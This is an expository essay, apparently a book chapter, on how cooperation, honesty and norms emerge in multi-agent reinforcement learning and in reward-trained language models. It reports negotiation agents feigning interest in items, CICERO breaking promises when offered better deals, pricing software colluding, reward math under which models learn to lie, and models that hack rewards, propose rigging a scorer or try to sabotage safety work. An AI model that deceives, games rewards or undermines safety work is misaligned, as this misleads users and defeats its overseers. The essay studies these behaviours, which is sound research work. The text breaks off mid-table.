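The negotiating agents built by Lewis and colleagues feigned interest in worthless items and then conceded them. Lewis and colleagues described numerous cases but didn't report how often this happened. They attributed the tactic to the agents' attempts to achieve their goals, and the scores suggest that planning mattered more than reward training. In the deals it reached with humans, an agent with reward training but no planning averaged 6.4 points to its partners' 7.5, hardly better than the plain imitator. An imitator that planned by simulating the rest of the conversation before each message, but had no reward training, averaged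 7.1 to its partners' 7.4. Only the agent with both reward training and planning outscored its partners.

The simulated partner in those plans also imitated people who were mostly honest, so it had little basis for discounting a false claim. If both sides had kept learning, the listener might have learned to discount claims of interest, and the lie would have stopped working. The experiment is better evidence of how an agent learns to treat trusting partners than of what two competitors learn from each other.

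The same experiment shows how easily agents can lose a shared language. Their reward depends only on how the hats and books are divided, so any code that both agents understand will work as well as English. Even with a frozen partner and regular returns to imitation, the reward-trained agent became slightly worse at predicting human messages. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. Some of those decisions were crude, such as the agents' tendency to rephrase the same demand turn after turn when negotiating with humans. This tactic worked better on the imitator than on people.

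The best-known surprises come from board games, where a program does not need its opponent to understand it. According to Leibo and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered several standard human opening sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations. In chess, AlphaZero gave up pieces for positional advantages in ways that surprised people, and professionals have since learned from its games.

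Diplomacy players need to understand each other. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win. They write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, and the order to support must match the order to attack exactly. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

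Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without any record of human games. They first tried the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which leaves no one to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78 per cent of the available score, after an adjustment for luck. But an agent trained only to defeat DORA won about 90 per cent of their games.

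In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the other six should get a seventh of the score, or 14.3 per cent. Two of the opponents had learned from people. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), was trained to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human games, and SearchBot, a stronger program, combined human data with planning.

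| One agent | Six opponents | Share of the score won by the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored more than an equal share against six DipNets, so it could cope with human-like players if they were weak enough. SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents. Against six SearchBots, DORA scored slightly less than an equal share. SearchBot collapsed against six DORAs, but any outsider is at a disadvantage when the other six players share a way of playing.

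The last two rows of the table compare two DORAs that learned by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each did very badly among copies of the other, so by the test of comparing strangers with copies, they were illegible even to each other. A difference in skill can't explain why both lost. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled into a different equilibrium. Two allies might coordinate equally well no matter which one attacks and which one supports, but an agent that has learned one arrangement fails among players who have learned the other.

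Starting from human play helped. The researchers trained another agent by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games, and it kept drawing its candidate moves from the human-trained network. It won 36.3 per cent of the score among six SearchBots, but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues later kept agents' play close to that of humans throughout training. None of these experiments tested honesty, because the players had no way to make a promise.

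### When repetition makes cooperation pay

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest way to protect cooperation is permanent retaliation. A player using this strategy, known as grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

Let w again be the chance that there is another round. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation and steady defection earn the same totals as they did against tit-for-tat. Cooperation is at least as good when

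3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, both choices earn 6 points. Tit-for-tat required w to be at least two thirds, because an agent could defect against it every other round and be forgiven each time.

Two agents that both play grim trigger will cooperate out of self-interest whenever w is above this threshold. But two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at any w, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Foerster and colleagues point to a theorem showing that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but whether the agents learn to cooperate depends on the learning process.

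Early in training they usually head the other way. Suppose that the partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected, and call the difference in probability d. If the agent cooperates now, it gives up 1 + q points in this round. In the next round, it gains d × (4 − p) points on average, discounted by w because that round may never come. If both agents cooperate about half the time and w is 0.9, cooperating pays only when

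0.9 × d × 3.5 > 1.5

This requires d to be at least 0.48. An untrained partner behaves much the same whatever the agent did last, so d is close to zero and both agents learn to defect. Once both defect, neither rewards the other for cooperating, so neither has an incentive to go back.

Independent learners also treat the partner as fixed. In the earlier example, each agent would have gone from 2.25 to 2.40 points by cooperating less if the other had stayed the same, but the other changed too, and each ended up with 2.04. A human bargainer might think about how the other person will react next week, but an independent learner does not predict how its partner will learn, even if the partner changes after every game.

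### Learners that take each other into account

Opponent-shaping methods take into account how an agent's own actions change what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced one such method, LOLA, in which an agent with strategy θ₁ predicts the learning step, Δθ₂, that a partner with strategy θ₂ is about to take. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to raise its expected score V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent does so to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Because Δθ₂ depends partly on θ₁, the agent can gain by acting in ways that lead the partner to learn to cooperate.

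Two LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 points a round in the repeated dilemma, close to the 1 point they would have lost by always cooperating, and mostly played something like tit-for-tat. In the coin game, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. But the agents could read each other's internal parameters. When they had to infer these from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from agents that ignore colour.

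LOLA agents cooperate because it raises their own scores, and they take more when they can. When a LOLA agent, which accounts for how its partner learns, played an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 points a round and its partner lost 1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, which lost 1.99 each.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without building in any such forecast. Their agents were networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game and could adapt during play. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection.

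The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. Agents that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out what an opponent was doing and adapt to it within a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one player defects often enough to take the larger share but makes cooperation the other's best reply. A new agent that trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both gradually became cooperative.

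A second test supports this explanation. When the researchers told agents at the start of each game whom they were facing, cooperation collapsed, even though the mixture of opponents was the same. An agent that knows its opponent in advance has less need to adapt during the game, and an opponent can't extort an agent that doesn't adapt.

This is an exception to the claim that competition leads to defection, and it required only ordinary RL and more varied opponents. Yet the agents' cooperation seems to rest more on mutual threats than on a shared standard of conduct. The game also had a fixed last round, in which an agent can defect without retaliation. If both agents foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds were enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small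 as theirs, but more capable agents might keep track of how many rounds remain and defect.

Self-play can also lead to cooperation when agents start out optimistic. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied a Q-learner playing a copy that shares its table of estimates. At first the agents always defect, but their estimated return from cooperating after mutual defection is higher than the actual return from defecting. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls below their estimate for cooperation. Because they share a table, they switch together, and after further adjustment they keep cooperating.

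The agents learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. It can't sustain cooperation with the payoffs used here. An agent that cheats a Pavlov player gains 2 points, loses 2 in the next round when both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. Since the game may end before the next round, cheating earns slightly more on average than cooperating. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues therefore applies only where the temptation to cheat is smaller relative to the benefit of cooperating.

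When sellers' pricing software cooperates, everyone else faces higher prices. A study of German petrol stations found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when competing stations used them too. The law forbids competing firms to agree on prices, but the reward used to train a seller's software doesn't include that rule. A high cooperation rate can therefore be a sign that agents are breaking a human norm.

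### Reputation, partner choice and punishment

People often behave decently toward someone they will deal with only once, partly because others may hear about it. Suppose an agent meets a new partner every round, and a fraction r of partners know its record. Partners defect if they know it has cheated and otherwise cooperate. An agent that always cheats earns 5 points in the first round and an average of 5 − 4r in each later one, while one that always cooperates earns 3 points every round. If each round counts w times as much as the one before, cooperation is at least as good as cheating when r × w is 0.5 or more. At w = 0.9, about 56 per cent of future partners must know about the cheating.

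The requirement is weaker if partners who know about the cheating can refuse to play. The cheat then gets 0 points from them instead of 1, so r × w need only reach 0.4. At w = 0.9, 44 per cent of partners would have to know. This works only if the cheat can't easily find people who haven't heard, or come back under another name.

A third remedy is to punish defection. Defecting never gains more than 2 points in a round, so an expected fine of more than 2 points makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If the group catches only one defection in four, the fine has to be above 8 points.

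Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, report that independent learners failed to find profitable alliances in simple models of economic competition. Such alliances would have required each agent to trust the other not to abandon their joint plan. When the researchers let the agents sign contracts with each other, the agents learned to form alliances and enforce them.

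In a 2022 experiment by Köster and colleagues, agents learned something closer to a social norm. They foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that the agents struggled to connect the two. They were better at learning to avoid the poisonous berries when eating them was taboo and other agents could punish offenders. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the results further because it gave the agents more practice in enforcing rules.

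Human societies have many pointless rules, so it is striking that the pointless taboo helped the agents learn to enforce a rule that mattered. But the researchers decided what was taboo. The agents learned to enforce and obey a rule, which is easier than inventing one, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have kept obeying it after punishment stopped.

All these remedies depend on what the designer of the environment allows. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, published in October 2026, deals with the harder case in which agents can't choose their partners and nobody changes their rewards. It proposes that each agent model its opponent, much as in opponent shaping.

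### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection is also a competition, and it produced people who keep promises to strangers. If competition could produce norms once, it might do so again among machines that compete for long enough.

The answer depends partly on what kind of competition shaped people. Humphrey's suggestion that intelligence evolved for manipulating others became known as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, after a 1988 book edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. They also collected reports of monkeys and apes deceiving one another. In the version Leibo and colleagues describe, the pressure for more intelligence lasted until anatomy kept human brains from growing any larger. On this account, competition explains social skill, but cooperation needs further explanation.

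The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human norms began with cooperation. In his account, early humans came to depend on one another to get food and had to choose good partners. Those who could pursue a shared goal and divide the results fairly were more likely to find partners again. As groups grew, the expectations between two partners developed into standards for everyone, which children learned from adults.

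The two accounts are partly compatible, since cooperative groups give manipulators more to gain, and a population of manipulators makes reliable partners more valuable. But they lead to different predictions for machines. If rivalry was the main cause of human social intelligence, agents that compete should become skilled at influencing others, with no particular reason to respect them. If mutual dependence was the main cause, norms should appear only where agents need each other. The experiments with learning agents fit the second prediction better, since cooperation appeared when the partners or the rules rewarded it and usually failed to appear otherwise. But these experiments used small agents in simple games, and their results can't establish what happened in human prehistory.

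Human norms also did not arise from competition alone. Children learn them largely by copying and listening to people who already follow them, and nobody works them out alone from wins and losses. Machines can acquire some of this ability to copy others through reinforcement learning. Gemp and colleagues describe agents that learned a route by watching a single human demonstration, although they had never trained on human data. This kind of imitation can pass on a norm that somebody already has.

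Machine training may lack several conditions that probably helped humans, including a rough equality of power. Even a strong person has to sleep, and several weaker people can act together against them, so mistreating others is risky for almost everyone. Under permanent retaliation, an agent that gets P points a round after cooperation breaks down has reason to cooperate only if w, the chance of future dealings, is at least 2/(5 − P). This threshold is 0.5 when P is 1. It rises to two thirds for an agent strong enough to get 2 points after a breakdown, and for one that gets 3 points, no chance of future dealings is high enough. An agent that strong may know exactly what its partners expect and lose nothing by ignoring it.

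Another condition is long dependence on others. Human children need years of care, and adults in small groups rely on the same people for food and protection for most of their lives. In the repeated game, this means w stays close to 1 for decades, and the punishment for cheating can be hunger or exile. An agent in training usually plays a short game, receives a score and starts again with no record of its past behavior. Developers could design longer relationships, but they would have to do it deliberately.

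People also meet many kinds of partners, while an agent in self-play may meet only itself. The experiments by Weis and colleagues suggest that variety matters a great deal. Gemp and colleagues report something similar for agents with different built-in preferences about how to divide rewards. Agents that trained in mixed populations learned more widely useful strategies than agents that trained among others like themselves.

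Finally, evolution gave people motives such as affection, guilt and anger at cheats, which influence them even when they expect to get away with something. RL could produce a comparable habit if agents could never tell during training whether a breach would be punished. Suppose that others punish nine breaches in ten, heavily enough that breaking the norm lowers an agent's reward on average. An agent that can't tell which breaches will go unpunished learns to follow the norm every time. If some sign reveals them, such as the absence of witnesses, the agent learns to break the norm in those cases and follow it in the rest. A more capable agent is likely to notice more of these signs.

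## What rewards do to a model that began by imitating people

Unlike agents that start from random moves, language models start training with rewards after pretraining, when they can already write like an honest person or a swindler. How much of that human behavior remains depends on what developers reward and how much they let training change the model.

### The combined recipe

Developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers before reward training, though some skip this step. When the reward is meant to reflect human approval, they typically show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choice.

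The model then writes several answers to each request in a batch. The reward model or an automatic check scores them, RL adjusts the probabilities, and the updated model answers a new batch. Nobody shows the model a better answer at this stage, so it can learn only from its own answers.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. People also disagree about what they want. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons.

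Developers often add a KL penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training, called the reference model, and charge the trained model for moving its probabilities away from the copy's. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, x is a whole answer and r(x) is its reward. The divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over answers sampled from π, so it is large if the model often gives answers the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

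At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise J any further. This means that r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the original model, exponentially tilted by the reward.

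Suppose the reference model lies in 1 per cent of its answers, and a lie earns 1 unit more reward than an honest answer. The formula multiplies the odds of lying, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model lies in this case, when the reference model lies 30 per cent of the time (as in the high-pressure sales described earlier), and when the reference model lies once in a million answers.

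| β | Reference model lies 1% of the time | Reference model lies 30% of the time | Reference model lies once in a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 54% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 98.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.99% | 2.2% |

The penalty discourages a lie only to the extent that the lie was rare to begin with, and it is the same for any other equally improbable output. A model that starts out lying 1 per cent of the time can end up lying every time with a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.46 units of reward, less than half of what the model gains from the extra lies.

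By the same arithmetic, rewards can also make a model more honest. If each lie loses 1 unit of reward instead, then at β = 0.2 the rate of lying falls from 1 per cent to about one answer in 15,000.

Without the penalty, a fully trained model would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in tasks from translation to storytelling, where reward-trained models became repetitive and less fluent.

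With the penalty, the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence. On this reading, the trained model writes what its human sources might have written, given some evidence that the answer scored well, so if deceit scores well, the model writes more as a deceitful person would.

An explicit penalty may matter less in practice than one would expect from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding one often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty gets more of the measured reward, but no more of what the developers want.

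Some newer training recipes leave out the penalty, which Cohen and colleagues described as standard in leading language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six RL algorithms without the penalty, following two earlier open projects, to avoid constraining learning. Adding back a small penalty (β = 0.001) left the model about as accurate on its first attempt but much less likely to solve a problem within 128 attempts. These were open models of modest size, and the leading companies may train theirs differently. Standard algorithms still limit the size of each update, so a model trained without the penalty moves away from its starting point gradually, but nothing in the objective pulls it back.

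### Why staying close may not prevent bad conduct

Cohen and Hutter defend pure imitation but are much more worried about imitation followed by rewards. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, they and two co-authors argue that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still do things no person would do.

Part of the problem is that the imitator has seen too few examples of some situations. Suppose people in some unusual position never lie, but the imitator gives lying a 1 per cent chance. This barely hurts its predictions, adding 0.01 nats of loss each time someone tells the truth. However, a reward-trained agent can then lie every time and incur a penalty of 4.6 nats. The penalty measures only the agent's divergence from the imitator. Its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite, because they never lie in that position.

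Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. It gives every computer program that might predict what the human does a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever would earn a near-maximal reward.

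Suppose the addition makes the program 20 bits longer. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator must still give the longer one about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over the rest of its life. The actual length of the addition depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the reward and the event.

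More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the supply of simple events that have never happened shrinks extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. Mixtral wrote the part of a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. An automatic rater scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

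When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent went silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent.

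If a behaviour adds 10 nats of divergence from the reference model, that model gives it a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep responding to a student's apologies with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent exploited an error in Mixtral's predictions of how people behave rather than a habit that people have.

A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the experiment tests only part of the theory. The proof relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple to describe, but silence is simple regardless of its reward. Real networks also aren't ideal imitators. The experiment is still a practical warning to developers that a limit can look tight per token and leave room for a permanent change in behaviour. Here, 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token.

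Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and ask a human for help when the models disagree. This would keep the agent from taking any action that the person would certainly never take. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and its need for help would limit how independently it could act.

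### Diplomacy agents held close to human play

The teaching agent had a crude reward. In Diplomacy, where the designers could reward exactly what they wanted, a similar penalty worked well.

After the self-taught DORA failed with unfamiliar players, Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus, which plans by maximising its expected score minus λ times its divergence from a network that imitates human players. The coefficient λ has the same role as β. During self-play, Diplodocus drew λ at random for each simulated player, so it practised with some players who stayed close to human habits and others who gave more weight to points.

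Diplodocus used a penalty weight λ of only 0.0001 for its own moves after the opening turn. At that value, one extra percentage point of the score outweighs almost any difference in how often people choose one move over another. Much of the penalty's effect must therefore have come through the other players. The agent learned to expect them to behave like people, which gave it a reason to follow human conventions too.

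The researchers tested it in 200 games, each with one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An equal share was again 14.3 per cent.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play held less closely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
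| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even BRBot. Its advantage over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High also stayed good at predicting human moves throughout training, whereas an agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play.

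None of these agents could talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented CICERO, which negotiates in English. Its planning system learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters and trained first on internet text, then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

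Diplomacy players lie, so a model that imitated them faithfully would lie too. The researchers used another program to pick out situations in which a player's messages seemed truthful. On these they trained a model to work out which moves a message proposes, then used it to label all the messages. From the labelled messages, the language model learned to write what a player planning particular moves would say. During a game, the planning system gave the language model the moves that CICERO actually intended to make that turn.

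In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93 per cent of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that knew neither the plan nor the state of the board. CICERO played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

CICERO revised its plan every time it sent or received a message. It could promise support that it planned to give, then receive a better offer and attack the player it had promised to help. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, who worked on CICERO and had earlier led the experiment on bargaining over hats and books, as saying it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but "sometimes it changes its mind". CICERO also had filters that blocked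 strategically poor messages, so it could withhold its plans from a player it was about to attack.

Commentators judged the result differently. An article in The Conversation called CICERO "almost entirely honest". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that CICERO wins most games but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The first requirement the paper lists for mastery is keeping words and actions consistent.

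The disagreement is partly about what honesty involves. CICERO's designers built it to be sincere, in the sense of saying what it currently intends. Human norms require more of a promise, which is supposed to hold even when a better offer arrives. The sincerity CICERO did have came from the researchers' choice of which messages to train on and their decision to give the language model the real plan, rather than from its rewards or plain imitation.

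### Inventing conduct or selecting it

The solution to the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can't produce an answer that has zero probability under that model. But real language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, and training without the penalty can move further from the reference model. Finding out whether RL teaches models anything new therefore requires experiments.

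Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The choice of k can determine which model scores higher. For example, a hypothetical base model might have a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its reward-trained version always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve 1 per cent, but with 128 attempts it would solve 72 per cent. The trained model would solve 60 per cent in both cases.

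The real results followed this pattern. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

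Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where code has to pass a whole set of tests. They also found that the trained model's answers to two competition problems were ones the base model would have been likely to write.

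A small model trained to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its own base model, however many attempts each was given. In these experiments, imitating a stronger model added new reasoning, while rewards mostly made existing reasoning more reliable.

The evidence is limited to models of up to 32 billion parameters, tested mostly on single questions with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggest that long interaction with an environment might. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side in its title, claiming that RL can go beyond the base model if a curriculum guides it. AlphaZero shows that RL can discover strong strategies with no human examples, so any limit comes from how developers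 apply RL to language models.

If RL mostly selects among behaviors the base model already has, a trained model's misconduct should be visible in advance. Developers could draw 10,000 answers from the base model and look for lies. A type of lie that appears once in a thousand answers would turn up about ten times. The misconduct would probably be familiar too, though rewards could make it far more frequent.

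If reinforcement learning produces strategies that the base model lacks, sampling the base model won't reveal them in advance. Existing norms might also not cover a new strategy, because people make rules mostly about things that somebody has done.

The silent teacher complicates the reassuring answer. The agent selected its behaviour from Mixtral's probabilities, but Mixtral probably did not learn that behaviour from people. A model that imitates people also makes mistakes about how they behave, and rewards can favour those mistakes as easily as actual human behaviour.

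Selection could also remove conduct that people value. In the mathematics experiments, RL eliminated some rare successes along with the failures. A model might likewise lose a scruple it shows only occasionally, such as refusing a profitable but shady request, because the refusal was never rewarded. This is conjecture, since Yue and colleagues studied only problem-solving.

### How narrow rewards change general conduct

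Rewards for one task can also affect behaviour in other tasks. In the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier, models fine-tuned to imitate insecure code became hostile in general conversation. Something similar can happen when a model discovers a bad habit for itself through rewards.

The usual habit is reward hacking, or earning a reward through a flaw in how developers measure success. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, a user asked a model how to improve a program that detects abusive comments. The program was judged only on whether its score was high enough, and the model suggested making the scoring function return a fixed high number.

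In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to hack its rewards. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, the models first learned about reward hacks from added pretraining text. They then went through RL in environments where those hacks worked, and reliably learned to use them. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work.

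The timing suggests a change in the model's general character, though it doesn't prove that cheating caused it. The link is more convincing because the researchers also reduced the spread of misconduct with a form of inoculation prompting. The effect of cheating, like that of writing insecure code, therefore seems to depend on whether the request called for it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct spreads too. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that made these traits hard to uphold in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require updating their software while most are working. A good response is to find a safer way to impress the visitors or to update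 only a few idle robots.

One model received 5 per cent of its RL training on these conversations, with rewards for showing the traits, and 95 per cent on OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model was trained on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing. The researchers gave both models 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

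In a narrower version of the experiment, the researchers trained another model only on conversations about health and tested it on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. In one test, a model faces programming tasks that it can't complete honestly, and a higher score means less cheating. The score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added training involved code.

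The content of the reward seems to have caused the change, since exposure to situations that call for honesty was not enough. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, scores improved significantly on seven of the ten tests they checked. When they used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of them.

The trait-trained model also refused more requests than the comparison model, 23.9 per cent compared with 13.2 per cent on the alignment tests and 2.7 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent in everyday conversations. Declining to answer can make a model look more honest, but the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

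Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real users, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The improvement therefore extends to realistic requests, though the full set of tests may overstate its size.

"Character" may also make what changed sound too unified. The evidence fits a loose collection of related habits better than a single quantity of goodness. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated (about 0.11 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a model that is more truthful than another isn't reliably better in other respects. But training on a few traits moved many scores together, which suggests that the habits are related.

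The researchers then tried to undo the improvement by instructing the models, before each conversation, to act as a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped following instructions.

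In a harsher test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On general alignment questions scored from 0 to 1, a model that had not yet been through RL lost 0.46 points, while the trait-trained model lost 0.07. Both became much worse at medicine. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from the effect of heavy RL in general, which might make any established behaviour harder to change. They also warn that training could entrench a harmful character as well as a good one.

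## Cooperation and human likeness at each stage of training

Developers of open models often publish the base model along with later versions. Researchers can give each version the same choice and see at which stage the behaviour changes, which they couldn't learn from testing only the finished assistant.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *COOPSHIFT* for seven families of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They took three checkpoints, or saved versions, from each family: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Three families used RL for the last stage. The other four used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model.

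Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. In the public goods game, each of three or five players either keeps a point or puts it into a pool that benefits everyone. Suppose there are three players and each contributed point returns 0.6 points to each of them. A player who contributes ends up 0.4 points worse off whatever the others do, but each player gets 1.8 points if all three contribute and only 1 point if nobody does. The models wrote a short rationale before each choice. Their prompts stated a 99 per cent chance of another round and the goal of earning points over the long run.

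### Less cooperation after post-training

The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the seven families and all the payoffs tested.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After SFT | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
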